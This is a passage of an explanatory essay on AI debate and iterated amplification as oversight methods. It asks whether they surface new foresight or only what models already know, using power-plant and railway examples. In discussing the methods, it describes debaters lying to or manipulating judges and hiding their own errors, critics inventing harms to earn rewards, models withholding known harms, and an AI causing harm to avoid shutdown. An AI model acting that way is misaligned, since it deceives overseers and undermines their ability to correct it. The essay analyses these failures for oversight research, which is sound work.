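# Whether AI debate and amplification produce new foresight or only bring out what models already know

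## What are debate and amplification?

Debate and amplification are two methods for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Researchers at OpenAI published the main papers on both in 2018. Both methods are part of scalable oversight, which looks for ways for a person with little time and limited knowledge to supervise a system that knows more. In debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers and a judge picks the winner. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of a model answer them, and combines the results into a final answer.

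Both methods aim to get truthful and useful answers from systems that are too capable to supervise directly. It is less clear whether either could reveal a consequence of a plan that no participant, including the model, already knew, or whether both only show the overseer what the strongest model already believes.

### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

A model learns from a training signal, which measures how well it is doing. In Go, a program can provide this signal by counting the score. For many other tasks, a person demonstrates the right behaviour or grades what the model did. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes some tasks as "beyond human scale" because a person can neither perform them nor judge the result. Its examples include setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network.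 One could wait and grade the outcome, but this can be slow. For the design of a public transit system, the paper estimates ten years per data point.

The shortcut of grading answers by how good they look can reward wrong ones. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, an account of debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, compare it to hiring a physicist and paying by how convincing the answers seem to a layperson. The physicist then has an incentive to give convincing answers without doing the work to get them right. They also cite a machine learning case in which human evaluators watched flat video clips of a model acting in a three-dimensional simulator, and the model learned behaviour that was wrong but looked right in the clips.

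The same shortcut is especially bad for foresight. If an evaluator grades a plan on how sound it appears, mentioning a harm that the evaluator would never have noticed won't raise the model's score and may lower it.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic game in five rules:

1. Two debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
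3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and each trains to maximise its chance of winning.

The judge's instruction can be as simple as to pick whoever "said the most useful true thing". The verdict serves as the reward. The model trains by self-play, competing against copies of itself as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did, so each improvement on one side makes the task harder for the other. Since human judges are slow and expensive, a separate model can learn to predict their verdicts and replace them in most debates.

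"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with the question of where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would probably side with Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's certainty is not a reason to stop, because the judge in this example could have felt certain twice and been wrong.

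A debater who changes answers loses, which keeps debates short. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob wins because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points, replies and replies to replies, but a debate follows only one path down it. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. The best opening move depends on an astronomically large tree of possible games, yet a novice can score one finished game between two strong players and learn something about which moves were good.

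OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, describes the passport problem as a flaw "which had not occurred to us". "Us" here means the human overseers. Nothing in the example suggests that the flaw was new to Alice, who may have known about passports all along and needed only a reason to bring them up.

Both debaters in this game choose their answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. To measure whether the truth wins, experimenters usually assign the correct answer to one debater, called honest, and an incorrect answer to the other, called dishonest. The method rests on a single claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting. The claim does not establish whether competition also leads debaters to look for considerations that neither of them has thought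 of.

Under the original proposal, the model can answer questions without a debate once training is over. The hope is that training against an opponent teaches the model to give answers that would withstand criticism, much as a trained Go program can suggest a strong move without playing out the game. The model could also debate itself before answering. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prefer to continue the debate when the model is in use, without a human judge. Their system accepts the first model's output unless the second model points out a flaw.

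This choice matters for catching unforeseen consequences. If the model simply answers, any foresight in its answer has to come from habits it learned in training on other questions. If an opponent still examines each new plan, there is a second chance to notice what its author missed.

### The amplification loop

Amplification is based on the assumption that people who cannot answer a question can often still say which smaller questions would help. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a network of servers and routers. A person could divide this task into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. These smaller tasks can be divided again, eventually into ones a person can do unaided, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

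Christiano and colleagues call the human expert $H$ and the model in training $X$. They write $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the combined system of one human and several copies of the model. One turn of the loop goes as follows:

1. The human receives a question $Q$ and asks a first subquestion, $Q_1$.
2. A copy of the model answers it. The human asks another subquestion, which may depend on that answer, and continues for a fixed number of rounds.
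3. The human combines the subanswers into an answer $A$ to the original question.
4. The model trains on pairs $(Q, A)$, learning to produce $A$ directly when it sees $Q$.
5. The improved model takes the place of the old one, and the loop starts again.

The fourth step is distillation, which turns the slow procedure, in which a human coordinates many calls to the model, into a single fast model that gives the same answers without help. To save human effort, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how the human chooses subquestions and combines results.

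Early in training, the model answers at random, so the human ignores it and answers only the questions a person can answer alone. The model learns to copy these simple answers. The human can then use the model's help to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those answers too. At each stage, the human working with copies of the model does modestly better than the model alone, and the model learns to match this improving performance. Even if ten copies working together do only a little better than one, the next model still has something to learn.

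*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Paul Christiano's scheme, likens the loop to the training of AlphaGo Zero. That program used a neural network to guess good moves, ran a compute-intensive search guided by those guesses to find better moves (amplification), and then trained the network to guess what the search had found (distillation). Christiano and colleagues point out a limit to the analogy. The rules of Go determine who won, so an external standard corrects the whole process. Amplification has no such standard, and what counts as a good answer is implicit in how the human divides questions and combines results.

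All the copies of the model know the same things, so anything the combined system gains over a single copy has to come from extra computation and from how the human divides the work and combines the results. Whether this can produce an answer that none of the parts contained is a separate question. The finished model doesn't have to reason the way the human did, because training keeps only the answers and discards the division into subquestions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the basic version of the method as repeatedly training a model $M$ to imitate $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, which it defines as a human answering a question with access to $M$.

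If the imitation were perfect and the loop ran forever, the result would be an idealisation called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they had such a machine. In effect, the person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without end.

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the non-profit Ought, gives each copy fifteen minutes and uses 351 × 5019 as its example. The person at the top might ask one copy for 300 × 5019 and another for 50 × 5019, then add 5019 to the results to get 1,761,669. Any copy that finds its piece too hard can split it again. People could carry out this procedure with a limit on the total number of calls. HCH is the same procedure without that limit.

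If everyone asks ten subquestions, a tree with just three levels below the top person already includes 1,111 people. Christiano and colleagues therefore describe a successfully trained model as approximating an exponentially large team of copies of the human.

### P, NP and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues use computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them, to study how much a limited judge could supervise in this way. Three classes of problems matter here.

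P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For example, an input of 100 symbols takes about 10,000 steps if the number of steps grows with the square of the length. If the number of steps instead doubles with every added symbol, the same input takes about $10^{30}$ steps, too many for any computer to finish.

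NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, however hard that evidence is to find. One example is whether a school can fit its classes into a given set of rooms, since a finished timetable is easy to check. Every problem in P is also in NP. Almost everyone doubts that every problem in NP is also in P, but nobody has settled the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* reports that many regard the conjecture that the two classes differ as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science.

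PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve using a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Examples include playing Go perfectly with a cap on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps, as long as the description of its state at any moment stays small. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most researchers believe it contains much more, though nobody has proved this.

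To connect these classes with supervision, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, here called $J$, that runs in polynomial time. If $J$ answers questions by itself, it can handle P. If a model proposes an answer $x$ and $J$ only checks it, the pair can handle NP. Suppose next that a second model may reply with an objection $y$. The first model wins if

$$\exists x\ \forall y\quad J(q, x, y) = 1,$$

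in words, if it has some answer to the question $q$ that the judge upholds against every possible objection. This reaches beyond NP, on the usual assumptions, and each further exchange adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. The theorem covers the case in which the number of exchanges may grow polynomially with the length of the question. For any problem in PSPACE, one can then choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in the debate gives the correct answer.

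Their example is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are actually 25. She then has to say how many lie below 50 and how many lie from 50 to 99. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of her figures must be too high. Bob picks one that is, Alice has to split that range in turn, and after at most seven splits they are arguing about a single number, perhaps 49, which Alice must call prime. The judge divides 49 by 7 and awards the win to Bob. The judge has only done some addition and checked one number, and settling a dispute about $2^n$ numbers would take only $n$ splits.

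For this to work, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the false count, and the sure way to know is to count the primes himself. He can do this under the theorem's assumptions, which place no limit on the debaters' computing power and have both play perfectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later observed that the honest strategy in the original framework may have to simulate exponentially many steps, which no real system can do. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only".

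The theorem therefore establishes that a weak judge need not be the bottleneck when the debaters can already work everything out. It does not establish what happens when the debaters are also limited and have not yet found the answer.

In theory, amplification can solve the same class of problems as debate, because PSPACE can also be defined through recursion of polynomial depth, and a tree of subquestions is a recursion of this kind. In practice, the two differ in who picks the questions. In standard amplification, a human or a model trained to imitate one picks them, while in debate an opponent picks them and can win by finding one that exposes a flaw in the other side's answer. Irving and colleagues see this as an apparent advantage of debate when good subquestions are too hard for people to think of, and they suggest that amplification could gain the same advantage by training its questioner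 as an adversary.

### A plan with an unseen side effect

Suppose a city asks an AI system to design an underground railway. The design includes drains that lower the groundwater along one stretch of the line. The old district above that stretch stands on timber piles, which have lasted for centuries because the water keeps air away from them. Once the groundwater drops, the piles will begin to rot, and twenty years later the houses will start to lean.

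Every fact needed to predict this is available. The system has learned how timber decays and has calculated the drainage, and a survey of the district's foundations is in the project files. Neither the system nor the engineers who will approve the plan have ever combined these facts. The system isn't hiding anything, so a method that only made it more candid would not help.

In a debate, an opponent that noticed the piles could win by pointing them out. Irving and colleagues expect a debater to warn the judge when the other side's proposal would have bad consequences, even if the proposal is far too long for the judge to read. But a debater can warn only of problems it has found, and in self-play the opponent is the same model, which has the same facts and hasn't connected them either. The opponent might also suspect that something is wrong with the drainage but be unable to say where the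 mistake is.

Amplification would at least prompt a search for risks. Christiano and colleagues sketch how to divide the comparison of two transit designs into subquestions, one of which is to search each design for risks or possible problems. A copy of the model given that task might ask how the tunnel would affect the groundwater, and then what in the neighbourhood depends on the groundwater level staying the same. Or it might divide the risks into cost overruns, noise and accidents, which is sensible but means that no subquestion considers the drains and the piles together. It is unclear whether either method would reveal the rotting piles before digging began.

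## What would count as foresight that nobody had before?

Whether anyone "already knew" about the railway's rotting piles depends on what knowing means, because the system had every fact it needed but had never put them together. On the transmission view, debate and amplification only carry to the overseer what the strongest model already believes, and a supporter can claim that the model knew about the danger all along. On the discovery view, these methods lead the participants to things that none of them knew at the start, and nobody knew about the piles until somebody worked it out. Supporters of the two views could agree about everything that happened in a debate and still disagree about whether it produced anything new.

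### One power plant, three harms

Suppose a utility asks an AI system to design a gas-fired power plant beside a river. The finished design would do harm in three ways.

The plant's warm cooling water will kill young salmon in the river every spring. The system inferred this while sizing the outlet pipe but left it out of its report because the utility asked only about cost and output. This is unspoken knowledge, which a model already represents but does not report.

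On frosty nights, the wind will carry vapour from the cooling towers over a nearby road bridge and coat the bridge in ice. The towers' output is in the design, the wind and temperatures are in the weather records, and the bridge is on the site map. The ice is a derivable consequence, meaning that it follows from what the participants know but none of them has worked it out.

An old, unmapped mine gallery runs beneath the plant's wastewater pond. One day the pond will break through and drain into a village's drinking water. The files contain no evidence of the gallery, so no amount of thinking about them will establish that it exists. Someone might still reason that forgotten mines are common in the region and recommend drilling a borehole.

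The two views disagree about the ice. To learn about the salmon, the overseer needs a candid answer, which a debater would give if mentioning the fish could win the debate. Somebody has to drill to learn about the gallery, and forecasters face the same limit whenever an outcome depends on facts that nobody has.

Logicians have an exact way to distinguish the ice example from the gallery example. They describe what someone knows by the range of situations it leaves open, so new information narrows the range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014) illustrates this with a waiter who brings a soda and an espresso to a table of two. Once one customer claims the soda, the waiter needn't ask about the espresso, because only one arrangement is left. The gallery exists in only some of the situations compatible with everything the participants know, so they need a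 new observation to establish whether it exists. The bridge ices over in all of those situations, so they can work that out by reasoning. Real consequences are rarely that certain, and a forecaster could usually claim only that something happens in nearly all of them.

$W$ describes pooled knowledge. Perhaps only the system knows how much vapour the towers emit, and only a local engineer knows which way the wind blows on frosty nights. They could then discover the ice just by combining these facts in conversation. Logicians use the term distributed knowledge for what a group would know if its members shared everything they knew. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* explains, the group can rule out any situation that at least one member can rule out. Copies of one model have nothing to pool with each other, though a human judge may know something they don't.

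### Harms an AI never thinks about

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published "Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think" on the forum LessWrong. He argues that an overseer who checks an AI's reasoning for harmful intent may find none because the AI isn't thinking about people at all. He compares this to the Hawaii chaff flower, which he says went extinct because people were building things nearby and probably weren't thinking about the flower much. He guesses that more than 99% of the extinctions humans cause are side effects of some large change to a species' surroundings. An AI that designs a fusion generator could kill people in the same way. To raise the alarm, the overseer would have to predict the consequences of a very complicated plan without help.

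Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, objected that an AI is unlikely to gain that much power without thinking about its operators, who will be watching for a grab for power. If they fail to notice one, the most obvious explanation is that the AI prevented them from noticing, which requires it to think about what they would notice. He grants that a powerful enough AI might not need to think about them, much as people can build a house on an ant colony without planning against the ants, but he considers this less likely. He would also ask the AI, every five minutes if necessary, whether people will be happy with the outcome of its proposed action. He expects AIs to find this question easy well before they could kill everyone by accident, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate.

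Shlegeris thus expects the dangerous harms to be like the salmon, and Wentworth expects them to be like the ice.

Wentworth replied that nobody knows how to train a model to turn a question into a query to its own picture of the world and translate the result back into words. The model may just produce the kind of text that tends to follow such a question. He added that people don't know what to ask. For example, "Will we be happy with the outcome?" leaves out effects that people would hate but won't notice. Another commenter suggested rewarding a model for criticisms that turn people against a plan, which is close to debate. Better training might solve the translation problem. The problem of what to ask is harder to resolve, because even a perfectly candid model could truthfully report that it knows of no danger to the bridge.

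One commenter expected a superhuman AI to track the side effects of its plans anyway, since any of them might affect its goals. Someone replied, "Lazy data structures". A lazy program computes a value only when another step needs it. A planner that worked this way could have everything it needed to predict the ice but never do so, because no step in designing a power plant depends on the state of a road bridge.

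A commenter called leogao then distinguished four cases. An AI might intend the harm, for instance to prevent its own shutdown. It might foresee the harm as a side effect and not care. It might negligently fail to foresee harm that it could have worked out, as in leogao's example of the chaff flower. Or it might be unable to foresee the harm however hard it tried.

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. A solution would expose harms that the model foresees and ignores, but leogao points out that it wouldn't help with harms the model doesn't foresee. It could even make those more common, because a model that expects people to shut it down once they learn what its plan will do has a reason to prefer plans whose harms it can't foresee.

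In the salmon example, the harm was foreseen and ignored, and in the ice example it came from negligence. In the mine gallery example it was unavoidable, at least for a system that can't order a borehole. But a harm could also be unavoidable when every relevant fact is recorded, if predicting it would take more computation than anyone has. So whether a harm counts as negligence or as unavoidable depends on how much effort one could expect of the system.

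### Old premises, new conclusions

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, would normally count the ice as something the system already knows. In its standard models, an agent knows whatever is true in every situation compatible with its information, and the bridge ices over in all of them. Write $K\varphi$ for "the system knows $\varphi$". One basic axiom is

$$K(\varphi \rightarrow \psi) \rightarrow (K\varphi \rightarrow K\psi).$$

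In words, a system that knows $\varphi$, and knows that $\varphi$ implies $\psi$, also knows $\psi$. Under another rule, the system knows every logical truth, which includes $\varphi \rightarrow \psi$ whenever $\psi$ follows logically from $\varphi$. Together, the two rules imply that a system knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. For example, anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic would also know that 8,051 is 83 × 97. If "knows" has this meaning, the transmission view is true of every derivable consequence by definition, and no experiment could count against it.

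In his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka recognised that a person can know $p$ and still fail to see that $p$ entails $q$. He later proposed that people treat some impossible situations as possible because they haven't noticed the contradiction in them. For the system that designed the plant, one such situation is a winter in which the towers run and the bridge stays dry. Other logicians distinguish implicit from explicit knowledge. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, an agent implicitly knows everything that follows from its information, but explicitly knows only the part it is aware of. By that definition, the system knows about the ice implicitly but not explicitly, and each side of the dispute can use "know" in its own sense.

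A similar puzzle arises for anyone who tries to measure information. On a standard account, a statement $P$ is more informative the less probable it is:

$$\mathrm{INF}(P) = -\log \Pr(P).$$

If $Q$ follows from $P$, then "$P$ and $Q$" is exactly as probable as $P$, so

$$\mathrm{INF}(P \wedge Q) = \mathrm{INF}(P),$$

and drawing the conclusion adds nothing. D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, trace the responses to this result. Carl Hempel accepted it and allowed only that a theorem may be "psychologically new" to us. Hintikka called it a scandal, because logic and mathematics would have no point if deduction gave us no new information in any sense.

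Hintikka's solution was to distinguish surface information from depth information. In *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, he calls a possibility merely apparent if it looks open until an inference rules it out. Surface information takes these possibilities into account, while depth information leaves them out. Deduction can increase surface information but never depth information. Working out that the bridge will ice over increases surface information.

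Hintikka's own measure covers only some arguments, and it treats all reasoning with "and", "or", "not" and "if" as uninformative because a mechanical procedure can always check it. D'Agostino and Floridi object that the procedure may never finish in practice. It lists every combination of true and false, and the list doubles in length with each added statement. Checking whether a conclusion follows is also at least as hard as any problem in NP, so if P and NP differ, no method will be fast in every case. They find it odd to say we have information that nobody could feasibly extract.

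D'Agostino and Floridi propose grading inferences by how much temporary supposing they require. Suppose the wind on frosty nights is always from the north or the west. A north wind ices the bridge, and a west wind ices the slip road beside it. To conclude that ice will form somewhere on the route, a reasoner supposes a north wind and works out what follows, then does the same for a west wind. D'Agostino and Floridi call these suppositions virtual information, because the reasoner didn't start with them. Reasoning that needs none takes little computation, and they regard it as truly uninformative. Allowing suppositions within suppositions makes more conclusions available but takes increasing computation. Newness is then a matter of degree, and this seems the right way to treat the ice prediction too. The more work it takes to infer from the files that the bridge will ice, the less sense it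 makes to say the system already knew.

In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo studies how people and machines gain knowledge without new observations. In one of her examples, someone knows that today is Wednesday and that a certain car park is best avoided on Wednesdays, but hasn't realised that they should avoid it today. In another, a user asks the language model GPT-4 whether 420 is 60% of 700. The model answers no, multiplies 700 by 0.60 to explain why, gets 420, and corrects itself.

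Lombrozo's explanation is that a mind can hold information in a form that some of its own processes can't use. Converting a Roman numeral to an Arabic one adds no facts, but makes it much easier to see whether the number is even. The implications of what people know are endless, while their time and memory are limited and they can't be sure what they will need later, so they work out conclusions when they need them. She also describes research on why language models often do better when they reason step by step. The benefit appeared when the training data covered related things in small clusters, so that a model could connect distant things only by chaining together nearby ones. A model trained on some texts about cooling towers and others about icy roads might need to connect the two in this way.

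GPT-4 caught its mistake without an opponent or a team of copies. In one study that Lombrozo cites, people assessed arguments without knowing that some were their own from earlier in the experiment, and they rejected their own invalid arguments about two-thirds of the time. A second look by the same person or model can therefore find much that the first missed, so we should credit a debate between copies of a model only with what it adds to a second look. More reasoning can also lead a model to conclude that there is a danger when there isn't one.

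### A test with equal effort

These distinctions suggest a definition that an experiment can use. New foresight is a correct prediction of a consequence that no participant would have given alone with comparable effort. An experiment on plans like the power plant could go as follows:

1. The experimenters choose plans with harms that they know about and the participants don't.
2. They run the debate or amplification, record which harms its final answer names, and add up the computation it used.
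3. They ask each participant, working alone with the same files, the same question about what could go wrong. Each gets as much computation as the whole protocol used, to spend on one long chain of reasoning or on many separate attempts.
4. They allow the same number of warnings in every final answer, so that nobody can succeed by listing everything.

If the participants start with different facts, another run should give one of them all the facts. Otherwise, a gain from sharing facts could be mistaken for a gain from argument.

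Repeated attempts matter more than one might expect. Suppose a model working alone mentions the ice in 2% of its answers, and a debate uses as much computation as 50 answers. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 mentions the ice is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

If a model warns about the ice in 2% of single answers, 50 answers sampled without an opponent would include the warning at least 60% of the time. A debate that exposes the ice 60% of the time therefore does no better than repeated sampling. An experimenter who leaves out this baseline will mistake a warning the model could already give for a new discovery.

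Fifty attempts also produce many false alarms, and the lone model has to choose its final warnings from among them. It might mention the ice in one of its lists and then drop it, while a debate keeps it. The debate has then helped someone recognise a warning the model could already produce, which is valuable to an overseer but closer to passing on a known warning than to discovering a new one.

The comparison can also go wrong if the model knows something but doesn't say it. If earlier training rewarded cheerful reports, a model might leave out the salmon when it works alone but mention them in a debate, where doing so wins. Experimenters would then wrongly count the salmon as new foresight. They can reduce this risk by rewarding the lone model for every real harm it names, but they can't prove from its answers alone that it held nothing back.

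It is just as easy to make the opposite error and conclude that a model knew something all along because it agrees when asked. After a debate has revealed the ice hazard, a fresh copy of the model would probably say yes if asked whether vapour from the towers could freeze on the bridge. But the question already connects the vapour to the bridge, and that connection was the discovery. Agreeing that two facts belong together is much easier than picking them out of thousands, just as checking a school timetable is easier than making one.

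Too generous a baseline has the same effect. Suppose the lone model mentions the ice only once in 10,000 answers. The ice would appear in a set of 50 attempts about 0.5% of the time, so a debate that exposed it in 60% of runs would be a clear case of new foresight. With 100,000 attempts, the lone model would almost certainly mention the ice at least once, and the same debate would look like mere retrieval. Any result therefore holds only for a stated amount of computation. Experimenters should repeat the comparison at several budgets, since a debate that does better than 50 solo attempts might do worse than 5,000.

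Training can also hide a gain from debate or amplification. After many debates, or several rounds of distillation, a model working alone might name the ice at once. Comparing its solo answers with its debates would then show no gain, even if the training had taught it to look for such harms. A fair test needs a copy of the model from before the training, and another that received the same amount of training without debate or amplification.

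## Does competition make debaters look for consequences nobody has considered?

The best argument for the discovery view is that competition gives debaters a reason to work out consequences that would otherwise never come up, even if neither debater knew about them at the start. An AI system can design the power plant without predicting the ice on the bridge, but in a debate about the plant, an opponent who mentions the ice may win.

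Irving and colleagues argue that training should lead to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater could do better by changing only its own. They hope that, at every such equilibrium, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can while "trying to uncover details or counterarguments the other agent missed". This depends on their central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It is also compatible with the transmission view, since a debater might already have known the detail that the other missed.

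The debate about Alaska and Bali shows how the incentive could lead debaters to consequences they hadn't considered. Suppose neither debater had thought about passports at the start. Once Bob names Bali, Alice is losing, and she can't switch to Hawaii without conceding. Her only chance is to find something wrong with Bali, so she might go through everything the trip requires until she thinks of the passport. Bob then has the same reason to look for a way to get a passport quickly.

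Irving and colleagues compare a losing debater to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight. The fight lowers the player's expected score but raises the chance of winning, which is all that counts. A losing debater may likewise search for subtle arguments that have some chance of proving important, or it may try lying. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could score debaters from −1 to 1 instead of naming a winner, which would make gambles less attractive. This might prevent some lies, but it could also discourage debaters from searching for real flaws that they are unlikely to find.

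The incentive also applies before the debate starts. If the judge can rank any two destinations, Alice can win only by opening with the best one, since Bob will otherwise name a better one. If she expects a capable opponent, she therefore has a reason to look for problems with Alaska before she proposes it. In the power plant example, a debater would likewise have a reason to check the bridge while the design can still change.

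However, the rules give debaters a reason to hide mistakes they discover in their own answers. If Alice realises halfway through that Alaska is a mistake, she loses the debate if she admits it. Irving and colleagues consider using a new pair of debaters at every step, so that the debater at step seven gains nothing by defending an error from step two. The judge would then have to score each step separately, which may be much harder than judging a whole debate. For example, an amateur can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes.

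### What self-play found in Go

The game-playing program AlphaZero is good evidence that competition can produce knowledge that no participant had at the start. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the program was given only the rules and began with random play. Within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and beat a world-champion program in each. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), a review, describes AlphaZero's playing styles as creative and different from established human strategies.

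AlphaZero started as an untrained network, which had no knowledge of good moves to pass on, and no human gave it any. So the transmission view is false as a claim about self-play in general. The strong moves could be derived from the rules, which determine how good each move is, but AlphaZero still had to find them.

Irving and colleagues regard AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. Counting the score always identifies the right winner and takes little computation, so the program is rewarded for a move that works even if every expert would have dismissed it. A human judge who has never heard of freezing vapour might dismiss a correct warning about the bridge. AlphaZero also has a complete list of legal moves and can try an odd one to see what happens. Debaters have no such list of the ways a power plant could hurt someone, and they can't build the plant repeatedly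 to find out.

AlphaZero's skill was also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the same design learned three games, but a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. A debater would have to learn how to look for problems in a new plan by arguing about other plans. This may be possible, since language models transfer much more between tasks than a Go network does, but AlphaZero's success is not evidence for it.

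### Paying for criticism

A simpler scheme, rewarding a model directly for bad news, came up in the comments on Wentworth's *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022). The commenter William_S asked why an AI that couldn't tell people whether they would be happy with a plan could still design a working fusion generator. Ramana Kumar replied that developers can easily get feedback on whether something works, for example from a sensor in a test run, but not on whether people will be happy with the outcome.

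William_S replied that developers can get feedback on a related task, writing a critique of the plan. The model receives a reward of 1 if people who read the critique expect to be unhappy with the outcome, and 0 otherwise. This training encourages the model to mention the ice even if nobody asked about it. This partly answers Wentworth's objection that overseers don't know what to ask, because the model selects what to criticise.

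But the reward depends on whether people become unhappy, so a critic can earn it by inventing a harm. If an invented geological fault under the plant alarms people as much as the ice does, the critic gets the same reward for less work. William_S acknowledged that a model might turn people against good plans, and suggested debate or some form of recursive evaluation as a remedy. In a debate, an opponent could point out that the site survey found no fault, and the critic would lose.

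False alarms are a problem in practice too. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes tests of CriticGPT, a model that criticises computer code. People working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, but the models produced many more nitpicks and imaginary bugs than humans did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, and models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. The researchers could adjust the balance between real and imaginary bugs with a search procedure, but were unsure where to set it.

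Debaters still have an incentive to manipulate the judge when they face an opponent. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to argue both sides. The critic won almost every debate with long critiques until they limited the critiques' length.

William_S thought the problem was hard but possibly solvable, and described two ways the remedy could still fail. People might ignore a true warning that the fusion generator will kill everyone, because they know the model can write an equally alarming critique of anything. Or the consequences might be so complicated that the model can't explain them well enough to earn the reward.

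### When a search is worth its cost

The theorem about debate and PSPACE assumes debaters have unlimited computing power, so searching doesn't limit what else they can do. Real debaters have limited resources, so any effort they spend looking for an unknown flaw leaves less for presenting an argument they already have.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a win is worth 10 points to Bob and a search costs 1. Bob will lose unless he finds a flaw in Alice's plan. If $q$ is the chance that a search finds one, and finding it wins the debate, his expected gain from searching is

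$$10q - 1.$$

On average, Bob gains 1 point by searching if his chance of success is 20% and loses half a point if it is 5%. He breaks even at 10%, so he should search only if his chance is higher than that.

Bob's chance of finding a flaw depends on how carefully Alice has checked her plans. Suppose that 40 out of every 100 plans contain a flaw the model is able to find, and that each search of a flawed plan finds the flaw half the time. If Alice hasn't checked her plans, Bob's first search of one has a 20% chance of success. If she searches every plan twice before submitting it and fixes what she finds, she removes 20 flaws in the first round and 10 in the second. Bob's chance then falls to 5%. Searching is no longer worth his effort, so he stops, and the 10 flaws Alice missed go unfound.

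Once Bob stops looking, Alice has no reason to keep checking, and once she stops, Bob benefits from looking again. Irving and colleagues worry about a similar cycle in training, in which both debaters learn to be honest and then forget how to point out flaws, until one goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of opponents from earlier stages sometimes prevents such cycles. The first version of AlphaGo used a pool like this, but later versions did not.

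Bob doesn't consider how much harm a flaw would do, because a win is worth 10 points whether he exposes a leaking roof or a poisoned river. Developers could award more points for serious flaws. If exposing one were worth 30 points, even the search with a 5% chance of success would have an expected gain of half a point. But the larger reward would also make it more tempting to invent serious flaws.

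### Whether the judge can recognise the danger

Finding a flaw helps Bob win only if he can convince the judge of it. If he has a 20% chance of finding the ice, and the judge would accept the warning only 40% of the time, his chance of winning through a search is 8%, which is no longer enough to justify searching. A weak judge therefore rejects some correct warnings and also leads debaters to stop looking for things the judge is unlikely to believe.

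People tend to assess an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues note that a debate follows only one line of argument, so Bob's case may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. For example, the judge might be sure that vapour from a cooling tower disperses long before it reaches a road. Alice and Bob both know that it doesn't disperse that quickly, so the debate may never turn to that point. The remedies Irving and colleagues suggest include having several judges vote, giving more weight to better judges, and finding out which questions people can't judge reliably.

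A danger may also depend on many small pieces of evidence. To show that the bridge is unsafe, Bob might need to combine years of weather records with the traffic and the slope of the road. He could summarise the evidence and let Alice challenge any part of it. Irving and colleagues expect this to work well if the parts combine by a simple operation like addition, such as counting the frosty nights when the wind blew in the wrong direction. They are unsure whether it works when the judge has to weigh different kinds of evidence.

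Sometimes the debater can't explain the danger either. In a section marked as highly speculative, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) discusses models that can produce good answers but can't always explain what makes other answers worse. Such a model might avoid putting cooling towers near bridges when it designs a plant, yet fail to say what is wrong with a design that puts them there. The paper recommends training models until they can criticise answers at least as well as they can generate them.

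### Two copies with one blind spot

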